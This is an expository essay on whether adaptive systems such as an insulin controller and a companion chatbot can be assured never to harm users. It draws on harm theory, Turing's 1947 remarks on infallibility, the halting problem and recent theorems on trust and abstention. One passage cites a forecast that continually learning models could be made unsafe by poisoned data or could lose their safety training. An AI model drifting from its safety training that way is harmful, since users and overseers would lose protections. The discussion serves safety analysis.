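# Whether adaptive systems can be assured never to harm the people they serve

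## What "never harm" and "adaptive" mean

An adaptive system is a machine or program whose behaviour changes with experience. Examples include spam filters, recommendation feeds and chatbots with a memory. People now rely on such systems for their health and even for company, and they would like to be told, as they are about a lift or a medicine, that the system will not hurt them. Whether anyone can justifiably promise this is an old question. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded much of computer science, came close to it in 1947, when he remarked that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. But being infallible means never giving a wrong answer, which is different from never causing harm. A system can give the wrong release date for a film without hurting anyone, and it can badly hurt someone in despair by giving a true answer bluntly.

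Engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. A guarantee is narrower, a proved statement that the property holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Most bridges are well assured without any such proof. If a guarantee's assumptions fail in use, it gives very little assurance.

Two systems will serve as test cases throughout. One is an insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost none of the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The controller takes a reading from a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets the rate of a pump. It also tunes itself to how strongly the user's body responds to a unit of insulin and how that response changes overnight. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, and too little lets glucose rise to levels that are eventually fatal.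 Both errors can be measured in units that doctors agree on.

The other is a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company and which keeps notes about them. A lonely man who talks to it every evening may be better off, or it may have led him to stop phoning his friends. There is no agreed unit for measuring this kind of harm, and he, his sister and the company that sells the chatbot could all disagree about how much it has harmed him, if at all.

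### Four ways to adapt

The language model behind a companion is usually a frozen system, meaning that its parameters, the numbers set during learning that determine its behaviour, no longer change in use. The companion still adapts within a conversation, because everything said so far is part of the input for the next reply. That adaptation disappears when the conversation ends unless the companion has stored memory, in which case the program writes notes about the user and feeds them into later conversations. After a year, two people who started with the same model can be talking to companions that behave quite differently, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

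In periodic retraining, the developer gathers data, trains a new version and releases it. The parameters stay fixed between releases, so testers can examine them. With continuous updating, there is no such fixed period. The insulin controller's estimates change after a meal or a bad night, and the changed controller sets the next dose without anyone having examined it.

Language models rarely work in this last way so far. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI governance, describe continual learning as a model's gradual acquisition and use of knowledge throughout its life, which typically requires its parameters to change. They say current language models are largely static because training on new tasks tends to erode skill at old ones (catastrophic forgetting). They also warn that a continually learning model could start out safe and become unsafe, either because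 malicious users feed it poisoned data or because it accidentally loses its safety training. This is a forecast about systems that hardly exist yet, but the accidental loss would be a case of the forgetting already seen in neural networks.

### Impossible, improbable, or not seen yet

A promise of "never" can mean that no possible history of inputs leads to harm. It can also mean that the probability of harm is below a stated bound, or only that nobody has seen any harm yet.

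The record of past behaviour is the easiest of these to obtain and provides the least assurance. A high-risk system can have a clean record over a short period, and even a long record may include none of the situations that matter. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that evaluating an AI system and finding no bad behaviour provides no guarantee. An adaptive system's record is weaker still, because part of it comes from an earlier version of the system.

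The same paper derives a possible bound on the probability of harm. When several theories of the world fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which, averaging their forecasts may understate the danger, because most of the theories may predict less harm than the right one. The most pessimistic forecast cannot understate it. Bengio and colleagues extend this idea to theories that are not equally plausible. Their method weights each theory by how well it has fitted the data so far, finds the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. A guardrail would block any action whose estimate is too high. The researchers prove that, with enough independent samples from a fixed source, the estimate does not fall below the true probability. When the data are not independent, the bound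 holds only with some probability, and a tighter bound holds with lower probability. The results also require that the true theory had some weight from the start. A user who hears "never" is unlikely to have these conditions in mind.

A bound also needs a unit, because a risk that is tiny per dose can be large per year. A controller that sets a dose every five minutes sets about 105,000 a year. If each dose carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, roughly one user in ten will suffer it within the year.

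### Worse off than what?

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event and leave open what counts as one. Most philosophers who define it do so by comparison: an act harms a person if she would have been better off had it not been performed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity. Choose a default action. Take what the system did and how the person fared, and use a causal model (a description of what depends on what) to work out how the same person would have fared under the default. Harm is the shortfall,

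*h* = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))],

where *U* is the person's utility and E averages over whatever the model leaves uncertain. Gains go into a separate account as benefit.

Richens and colleagues' example of a treatment with side effects shows why the two accounts should stay separate. A disease kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% live. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% also live. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40% but harms 10%, the allergic patients who would have recovered by themselves. The net benefit is 30% in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility, so a system that maximises expected utility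 ranks the two treatments equally, though few doctors would. They propose giving harm extra weight. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where harm means symptoms worse than without the drug, a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

A withheld warning is harder to classify. Suppose the user's glucose falls at night, the controller's alarm stays silent, and he has a seizure. If the default is that the alarm sounds, the silence harmed him. If the default is silence, the harm is zero, because the outcome is no worse than the default. Richens and colleagues accept that harm depends on the default. On their account, a bystander who leaves a dying patient untreated does no harm, but a doctor with a duty to treat does, because the implied default differs. People buy the controller partly for its alarm, so an alarm that sounds is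 the obvious default. The choice is harder if the companion's user mentions that he has stopped taking his medication and the companion changes the subject. It is far from clear whether the companion replaced a nurse, who would have said something, or a diary, which would not.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies the default to the outcome instead of the action, using a default utility that is roughly the level of well-being the person may expect. An act harms her if she ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off.

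Their main example involves a withheld warning. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. The utilities are 0 for the collision, 0.5 for the fence and 1 for no injury. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob insists there was a third option, which was to alert him so that he could swerve clear. If that option is included and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which options to include and what Bob could have done in 8 seconds.

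Each side has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug and sets off a rare allergic reaction. The patient was clearly harmed, but Richens and colleagues' account gives zero harm if the standard drug is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and need not be the proper thing to do, so the comparison should be with no treatment. That works, but it means choosing the baseline with the answer in mind. They object in turn that Beckers and colleagues' account counts treatment 1 as harmful, even though it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment. Some patients who die on treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2, so the account counts them as harmed by treatment 1 when the model includes all three options and survival is the default. In the example, that is 16% of patients, and the same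 calculation for treatment 2 also gives 16%, so the account misses the difference between the treatments that doctors care about.

The accounts also disagree about what counts as a cause. If a thief robs you a moment before a second thief would have, the first robbery leaves you no worse off, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without it would show no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by letting the analyst hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the second thief took nothing. Richens and colleagues also count the robbery as a harm, but they do so by considering only the direct path from the robbery to the loss. They object that letting the analyst hold any fact fixed is too permissive. In their example, an officer leaves a soldier to drown while two snipers watch, one who will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue and one who will shoot if he does not. The soldier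 dies either way, but if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a harm. Whether inaction counts as harm matters for a system that people will blame for staying silent.

Both accounts are hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of treatment 2 would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it, which is consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. The 10% figure above depends on assuming that the allergy and natural recovery are independent. For the insulin controller, one can at least use a model of the user's metabolism to estimate what a different dose would have done. For the companion, one would need a model of the evenings the man would otherwise have spent with his friends.

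*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses an invented example of tuberculosis treatments to show that comparing treatments person by person can also rank them in a circle. Untreated, one patient in six dies and the others keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. Strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud would instead rank treatments by expected utility, which avoids such circles but cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

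The circle arises only because the baseline changes with each comparison. A less drastic way to avoid it is to compare every option with one fixed default, which gives each option a single number. Head counts are in current use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines a "harm rate" as the share of individuals whom one action leaves worse off than another. Adaptive systems also make it easy to use a changing baseline. A developer who compares each retrained version only with the previous one could approve two updates in a row and end up with a version that leaves most users worse off than the one first approved.

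A system harms a person when something it does or fails to do makes that person worse off relative to a stated baseline. Without that baseline, the claim "it will never harm you" is incomplete.

### Why a ban on all harm can forbid everything

The best-known attempt to write "never harm" into a machine is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. A robot can always obey this law if its choice affects only one person, it knows the outcome of each option, and harm means leaving her worse off than another option would. It can then choose whichever option leaves her best off. The law breaks down if any of these conditions fails.

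Even when the outcomes of each action are known, every option may carry some risk of harm. Suppose an insulin pump's glucose sensor shows a low reading at night. The reading may be true, or the user may be lying on the sensor, which can produce false lows. If the controller keeps the insulin flowing and the reading is true, he may have a seizure. If it cuts the insulin and the reading is false, his glucose climbs for hours. Each choice has some chance of leaving him worse off than the other would have, and there is no neutral third option, because leaving the pump alone keeps the insulin flowing. If "never harm" means that harm must be impossible, it rules out both choices. If it means that the probability of harm must stay below a bound, one of them may be allowed, depending on what bound is acceptable.

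If harm means falling below a level that no option reaches, every option is harmful. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot breaks down when a psychologist points out that it will hurt two of her colleagues whether it gives them the answer they want or withholds it. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an outcome as harm only if it falls below the level and a better alternative was available. Otherwise, they note, successful surgery that can bring only temporary relief would count as harming the patient.

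Deleting the clause about inaction doesn't solve the problem. Asimov also tried that, in "Little Lost Robot", where the psychologist explains that a robot without the clause could drop a weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. Even without such a plan, the insulin controller could let its user die and still comply with the shortened rule, by never delivering a dose.

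### The halting problem

Even if everyone agrees on the comparison, the options and the person, calling harm "impossible" requires a statement about everything a program might ever do. Such statements are subject to a limit that goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops, and otherwise it runs for ever. The halting problem is to write a single program, *H*, that takes the text of any program *P* and any input *x* and always correctly prints "halts" or "runs for ever", but no such program exists.

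To prove this, suppose that someone has written *H*. They could use it to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program *P* and runs *H* to find out what *P* does when its input is its own text. If *H* prints "halts", *D* enters an endless loop. If *H* prints "runs for ever", *D* stops. Now suppose that someone runs *D* on its own text. If *D* halts, then *H*, which is always right, printed "halts", but that makes *D* loop. If *D* runs for ever, then *H* printed "runs for ever", but that makes *D* stop. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can have written *H*.

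A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. Many individual programs can still be proved to halt. Whether a program halts within a million steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and see. The proof also doesn't apply to a checker that may sometimes answer "I don't know", because *D* can only do the opposite of a definite answer.

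## Turing's argument that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent

Turing relied on the difference between a wrong answer and no answer in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. He was describing the Automatic Computing Engine, a still unbuilt computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and he spent most of the lecture on how its memory would work and how people would program it. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the text for *The Essential Turing* (2004), knows of no earlier public lecture that mentioned computer intelligence.

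Turing makes the remark about infallibility near the end, after discussing the claim that computers can only do what people tell them to do. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, traces this claim to a letter the mathematician Douglas Hartree sent to *The Times* the previous November. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), had publicly backed Hartree, and Gonçalves thinks Turing was deliberately challenging both men.

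Turing agreed that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail. But he imagined a machine whose initial instructions could sometimes modify themselves. After a while they might have changed "out of all recognition", although the machine was still doing useful calculations, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he felt that one would have to call such a machine intelligent. It would also be an adaptive system, because it changes its own program. Turing had machines that learn in mind when he went on to defend machines that make mistakes.

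### The objection and the reply

Turing first set out an argument against his own view. Logicians had shown that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly decide, for every formula, whether the system can prove it. A proof in such a system is a finite list of formulae, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check a proof line by line. It can also search for a proof by trying every possible list in order of length. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run for ever without showing that there is none. No other method works in every case either, because formulae in these systems can state that a given program halts. A machine that could decide whether every formula is provable would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

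A machine built for this job must therefore sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician has something the machine lacks, because he would search for new methods of proof until he reached a decision about any given formula.

Turing replied by proposing a machine that sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of none. For example, its makers could add a time limit to the search, so that the machine prints "unprovable" after a million steps without a proof. The machine would then always answer, but it would be wrong about every provable formula whose proof takes longer to find. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a machine that always answers and is never wrong.

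Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, Turing said. People overlook these blunders and give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He asked for "fair play". The objection had made the machine look inferior by allowing the mathematician, but not the machine, to be wrong. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Several theorems prove almost exactly that, he added, but they do not address how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not presented as infallible.

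The theorem does not quite support this conclusion. It shows that a machine that is never wrong must leave some formulae undecided. The conclusion also requires the premise that leaving questions undecided shows a lack of intelligence, which Turing took from his opponents. He later gave a good reason to doubt it. In a radio talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", which Copeland also reprints, he described a machine that looks for a proof or disproof of any formula in *Principia Mathematica*, a logical system for mathematics. If neither exists, the machine runs for ever. Turing thought this was not very different from the behaviour of mathematicians, who had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without settling it (Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s). If failing to settle it for so long did not make mathematicians unintelligent, a machine that is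 never wrong but sometimes gives no answer may be intelligent too.

The sentence holds if "infallible" means always giving the right answer, but then no machine for this job is infallible, whether it is intelligent or not. Anyone who builds a machine to judge all the formulae must choose between wrong answers, silence or a mix of the two. However many of the machine's failures its makers fix, infinitely many remain. If it failed on only finitely many formulae, someone could in principle add a list of the right answers for those and get a perfect sorter, which cannot exist.

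### Mistakes that come from ability

In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing answered the same objection more bluntly. He said it assumes that the machine must not make mistakes, and that intelligence does not require this. His example was a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who is said to have been asked by a teacher as a boy to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and to have immediately written down 483. Presumably he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps, which let him multiply instead of adding them one at a time.

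Turing then supposed that the teacher sets five sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. Each number appears to be 11 more than the last, but the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might have used his shortcut again and answered 1,887 instead of the correct 1,888. Turing thought the less intelligent children would probably not have made this mistake.

A self-tuning insulin controller takes the same kind of shortcut. If its user's glucose has risen before dawn every day for weeks, it will learn to give extra insulin before dawn. One morning, after an evening of hard exercise, the rise doesn't come, and the controller gives extra insulin by mistake, which an untuned pump would not have done. The user may have a seizure, which is far more serious than the mark Gauss would have lost.

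Turing had already connected intelligence with error in 1945, in his design proposal for the computer, where he wrote that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He was writing about chess. Copeland thinks he probably had heuristic search in mind. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to skip most possibilities, so it risks skipping the right one. Turing knew this risk from the bombe, the wartime codebreaking machine.

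By 1951 Turing's claim was stronger. He said in the radio talk that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit upon an entirely new method. His evidence was that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods. He offered this observation about people as a belief, and it doesn't carry over to machines without an argument. One program can guess freely at proofs while a second checks each guess and prints only the proofs that pass. Most of the guesses will be wrong, but the system will print no false theorems. This works because a machine can check a proof mechanically even when it has no reliable way of finding one, but there is no such check for a companion chatbot's reply to a man whose wife has just died.

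In the same talk, Turing proposed that instead of being infallible, a machine should make true statements more often than false ones, though he did not think anyone could state exactly how much more often. Making every true statement sooner or later would not be enough, because a machine that prints all possible statements does that, and its verdicts are worthless. He also thought a machine would reveal itself as a machine if it kept making the same sort of mistake and nobody could argue it out of it, so he wanted it to learn from experience. He imagined a schoolmaster teaching the machine, which would spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go. If the mechanic suspects that the machine has been working incorrectly, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Mistakes in this setting do little harm, because the worst that can happen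 is a lost game and some lost time.

### Why learning does not give certainty

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design, as when the controller's pump jams. An error of conclusion happens when a machine works as designed but produces a false statement, as when the controller correctly follows its procedure and concludes that its user needs more insulin than he does. Turing thought that people who say machines cannot make mistakes are confusing the two. He wrote that a machine that draws general conclusions from past cases must be expected to go wrong occasionally, even when every part of it works.

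Later in the paper, Turing claimed that learnt processes do not produce complete certainty, because if they did, they could not be unlearnt. The sentence just before this has puzzled scholars. It concerns a machine that learns to pass for a human being, and in the printed version Turing predicts that "human fallibility" will be "omitted" in a natural way, without special coaching. Taken literally, this seems to mean that a taught machine would not be fallible, which hardly fits his claim about certainty. Copeland presumes that "omitted" is a misprint. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, keeps the word and takes it to mean "omitted from the teaching", since the machine picks up fallibility as it learns and nobody has to teach it to make mistakes. On either view, a machine that learns becomes fallible without anyone intending it.

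The argument about unlearning is weaker than it looks, because something that can be unlearnt may go wrong later but still be faultless now. A child can know the multiplication table perfectly today and have forgotten half of it in ten years. But a promise never to cause harm also covers the future. A controller that can improve its estimate from last night's readings can also make it worse if the sensor was faulty. A frozen system does not have this problem, because nothing that happens in use can change what it learnt.

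Turing also noticed that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that only less important rules change, those "claiming only an ephemeral validity". For example, from week to week the controller changes its estimate of how strongly its user responds to insulin, but the procedure for revising that estimate stays the same.

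Scholars disagree about what learning was meant to achieve. Copeland suggests that Turing thought a machine's ability to learn new methods ultimately defeats the mathematical objection. In the simplest case, a human tutor gives the machine a better method whenever it answers wrongly, which turns it into a different machine that can prove more. Copeland's evidence is that Turing moves straight from the objection to learning in the 1951 talk. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008) argues instead that Turing's replies to the mathematical objection are straightforward and that learning machines belong with his reply to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

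Turing's point about unchanging rules supports the second view, at least for a machine that learns only by its own searching. Such a machine and its fixed procedure for changing itself make up a single program, so the theorem applies to it. For some formulae it will give no answer or a wrong one, however long it learns. If a machine has a tutor, what it can eventually prove depends partly on the tutor, and the theorem does not cover the two together unless the tutor also follows a program. Copeland's account can therefore be right about taught machines, but it attributes their success to what a human adds, and so leaves open what humans can do.

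### Lucas, Penrose and the limits of people

Others have used the same body of theorems to argue that people are not machines. Kurt Gödel proved the best known of these theorems. He showed how to construct a sentence, *G*, for any logical system that is strong enough for arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs. *G* amounts to "this system cannot prove *G*". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

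In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas concluded from this that nobody can explain minds as machines. He argued that the statements provable by any machine meant to model his mind make up a logical system with its own sentence *G*. The machine cannot prove *G*, but Lucas can see that it is true, so he is not that machine. According to Copeland, the logician Emil Post had formulated a version of this argument as early as 1921, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has defended another since 1989.

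Turing had already published a reply by 1950. His short answer was that every particular machine has limits, but people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He did not think this settled the matter. He admitted that whenever a questioner asks a machine the right critical question and gets a definite answer, the answer is wrong, and the questioner feels superior. But he argued that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased. The questioner has also beaten only one machine. Another may answer the same question correctly, and nobody can beat all machines at once.

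The point that people make mistakes is the most damaging part of this reply. Lucas can only conclude that *G* is true if he knows that the machine's system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including *G*. He can reasonably claim to know this about a simple system that mathematicians understand well, but the claim is probably false for a program complicated enough to imitate a working mathematician, blunders included. A defender of Lucas could say that mathematicians withdraw their blunders when someone points them out, so the machine should model their considered judgement instead. Lucas would then need to know that their considered judgement is consistent, which nobody has shown.

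Copeland raises a different difficulty. If the argument works, it rules out not just ordinary computers but also "oracle machines", imaginary computers Turing described in the 1930s that can look up answers no program could work out. It is hard to say what scientific account of the mind would be left. Penrose accepts that his argument applies this widely and concludes that the mind is "something very mysterious".

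Turing may have agreed with Lucas about mathematicians more than his replies suggest. His 1936 paper defined a sequence of digits that no program can print. He thought someone might still be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but after enough of them "an essentially new method is necessary". In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland argues that Turing was imagining a mathematician who creates new methods as needed and so gets as far along the sequence as he likes. Gualtiero Piccinini had discussed the same passage in 2003. If Copeland is right, Turing did not believe that any fixed set of rules limits what mathematicians can prove. He would still have disagreed with Lucas about machines, because he expected them to find new methods too if people let them learn and make mistakes.

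### "Fair play" as a standard for judges

Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, argues that the plea for fair play is the most important part of the 1947 passage, and that scholars have mostly overlooked it. He thinks Turing was worried that people would judge a machine more harshly than a human who does the same task. On this view, the passage is mainly about the judges, and the Turing test was a way to keep prejudice out of their judgments.

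Estrada also stresses Turing's next point in the lecture, that a human mathematician has had a long training, so the machine must have contact with human beings too, "in order that it may adapt itself to their standards". If people refuse to deal with a machine until it is perfect, it can't learn what they want from it.

This fits the text well, but Turing was asking for fair play in tests of a machine's intelligence, which is no reason to forgive an insulin controller as readily as a mathematician. Estrada himself allows that people might hold driverless cars to stricter safety standards than human drivers, and that unequal standards are not necessarily unethical. There are also good reasons to be lenient with mathematicians that do not apply to the controller. A false proof does no harm until somebody relies on it, and its author can try again, whereas an insulin overdose can take effect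 while the user is asleep and may kill him.

### From wrong answers to injured people

Turing was discussing mathematical error in these passages, not injury to a machine's users. Anyone who quotes him to show that an adaptive system must sometimes hurt somebody has to add several premises, most of them doubtful.

The theorems concern unlimited classes of questions. If there are only finitely many questions, someone can in principle write down all the right answers, and a machine that looks them up is never wrong. For example, if a glucose sensor reports whole numbers from 40 to 400 and a controller sets each dose from the last two readings, there are 130,321 possible pairs. An engineer could use a computer to compare the controller's dose for each pair with the dose that doctors prescribe. Adaptation makes this kind of check impractical. If the dose depends on a whole day of readings, taken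 every five minutes, there are more than 10^736 possible sequences. This difficulty comes from the number of cases and does not depend on the theorems about undecidability.

A class of problems can be unlimited and still easy. The addition method taught in schools gives the right answer for any two whole numbers, so a narrow machine that uses it makes no mistakes as long as its parts work and it has enough memory. And even if infallibility did exclude intelligence, people could choose to do without intelligence. Someone who needs insulin wants the right dose and has no particular reason to care whether the device that delivers it is intelligent.

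Turing held machines to strict standards on narrow tasks. Earlier in the 1947 lecture, he said that a person calculating by hand can use common sense to judge how accurate the results are. He said this is no longer possible with a digital computer, so the bounds on its errors "must be based on some proved inequalities". Errors can also be estimated by repeating a calculation with different rounding and seeing how much the results vary, but he thought such statistical estimates "leave much in doubt". He also wanted programs to check themselves frequently, and the machine to stop and display which check had failed. He asked for tolerance of mistakes only for machines that try out new methods. An insulin controller does both kinds of work, since it must add up doses correctly and guess how its user's body will respond.

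In mathematics, a machine can also avoid error by printing nothing when it has no proof, which affects no one. This is less useful for the controller, because even doing nothing affects the people it serves.

The largest gap is between error and harm. A proof that errors are unavoidable does not show that harm is unavoidable unless some of those errors hurt people, and designers have some control over that. The time-limited proof search, for example, may call a provable formula unprovable, but it never calls an unprovable formula provable. If only one kind of mistake does damage, a designer can try to build a machine that makes only the other kind. This approach doesn't help much with insulin, where too much and too little are both dangerous.

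Turing's remark about drawing conclusions from past cases applies to adaptive systems much better than his slogan does, and it doesn't depend on any theorem about formulae. Suppose a man has gone to bed at eleven on thirty nights in a row, and his glucose has risen at four each morning. The rise might depend on the time of day, or it might come five hours after he goes to bed. On the thirty-first night he stays up until two. The two explanations now call for different doses at four, and the controller has to give one or the other. Whichever it gives, that dose could be wrong for some user with the same thirty-night record. Data from more varied nights would settle this question, but there will be others that the controller's data cannot yet answer. How badly a wrong dose hurts the user depends on how wrong it is and how his body reacts.

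## Later theorems on error, trust and saying "I don't know"

A machine can avoid wrong answers by staying silent whenever it might be wrong. Two recent theorems about what such a machine has to give up have conclusions close to Turing's. Their proofs depend on questions that hardly anyone would ask, but language models also give wrong answers to much simpler questions that they should have left unanswered.

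### Why an accurate system must miss something

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), presented at the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, proves that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, for example by printing "don't know", but any answer it has some chance of giving must be right. It is *trusted* by a group of people if they all assume, rightly or wrongly, that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* at a task if it has some chance of solving each problem that a person can solve with a proof.

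Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Answering "yes" would be false because the answer was not "no", and answering "no" would be false because it was. An accurate chatbot must therefore abstain. A bystander who trusts the chatbot can work this out in advance and correctly say that the answer is no.

In Panigrahy and Sharan's version, a system *A* receives the text of a program and reports that it always halts, reports that it does not, or prints "don't know". Now take a program *Q* that runs *A* on *Q*'s own text. *Q* loops forever if *A* reports that *Q* halts, and stops at once if *A* gives any other output, including "don't know". A report that *Q* halts would therefore be false. So if *A* is accurate and always gives some output, it gives a different one, and *Q* halts. A report that *Q* does not halt would also be false, so *A* has to print "don't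 know", even though anyone who trusts *A* can follow these steps and conclude that *Q* halts. Unlike the program in the halting proof, *Q* also makes use of the "don't know" output.

This short version assumes that *A* always produces an output and doesn't use chance. The full proof drops both assumptions by using a complete record of the steps *A* takes. Its program receives the text of some program *P* and a supposed record of *A* examining *P*. It checks the record line by line, which always ends. If the record is valid and finishes with the verdict that *P* always halts, the program runs *P* on the same text and record and returns something different from what *P* returns. Otherwise it returns 0. If *A* is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs *P* only after *A* has correctly found that *P* always halts. But no valid record can finish with that verdict about the program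 itself. If one did, the program, given its own text and that record, would have to return something different from what it returns. Even a very unlikely correct answer would leave such a record, so a system that uses chance has zero probability of giving the right answer.

At most two of the three properties can therefore hold together. If *A* is accurate and trusted, its users can settle a question that it can't, so it falls short of human-level reasoning. If it is trusted and reports that *Q* halts, it is not accurate. It can be accurate and have human-level reasoning only if nobody trusts it. Without trust, nobody can use the argument above to prove that *Q* halts, so *A* can leave *Q* unanswered and still have human-level reasoning. Once people trust *A*, it falls below human level by this definition, even though *A* itself hasn't changed.

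The users' advantage comes from an extra premise, so it does not show that they reason better. They can assume that *A* is accurate, while *A* would make a false report if it acted on the same assumption. A second machine could settle *Q* as easily as a person if its makers let it assume that *A* is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to distinguish human reasoning from that of all machines. The premise could also be wrong, and if people trust *A* only because it passed its tests, their proof that *Q* halts is no more reliable than those tests.

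Retraining does not remove the problem. A developer could train a new version of *A* to recognise *Q*, but the same construction would then produce another program that the new version must miss.

### Time limits, harmful programs and probabilities

The result also holds for the decidable question of whether a program halts within *T* steps. A program can be written to run *A* on this question about itself, then halt if *A* reports that it does not halt within *T* steps and loop otherwise. If *A* gave that report early, the program would halt within the limit and make the report false. So the program does not halt within *T* steps, and someone who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines, however large *T* is. *A* must print "don't know" unless it works for almost *T* steps, about as long as it would take to run the program and find out. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a route-finding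 problem by treating each state of the program as a place and each step as a road. A person can then quickly prove that no route exists on a map where *A* needs nearly as many steps as there are places.

The same construction works for properties other than halting. A program is harmless here if it never enters any state on a predetermined list of harmful states. A program can run the checker *A* on its own text, enter a harmful state if *A* certifies it as harmless, and otherwise do nothing. If *A* is accurate, always halts and does not enter harmful states itself, then this program is harmless, but *A* never certifies it. Any such checker therefore fails to certify some harmless programs.

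Panigrahy and Sharan also consider *calibration*, a weaker requirement than accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In their version, *A* runs repeatedly on the same program. If *A* ever answers "halts", the share of runs in which it does so must be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. The program they use to test this requirement samples *A*'s answers about itself until it can tell with high confidence whether "halts" comes up more or less than half the time. It then loops if the share is more than half and halts if it is less. If *A* answers "halts" in 80% of runs, the program almost never halts, and if *A* does so in 20% of runs, the program almost always halts. If the share is exactly half, the sampling will probably never end. A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts"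 for this program, although the program then halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains, but their proof does not exclude an occasional "does not halt", which their definition would allow.

All of these programs run the system and then do the opposite of what it reports. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that this is a worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the system may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system that solved every problem anyone cares about but not *Q* would fail it. An insulin controller never has to determine whether *Q* halts, and its user loses nothing if it gives no answer.

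### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that a machine becomes fallible if it attempts *consistent reasoning* and always gives an answer. Consistent reasoning is the ability to answer a question however it is worded, which people can usually do. For example, someone who can tell that Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, can also tell if the question mentions John first.

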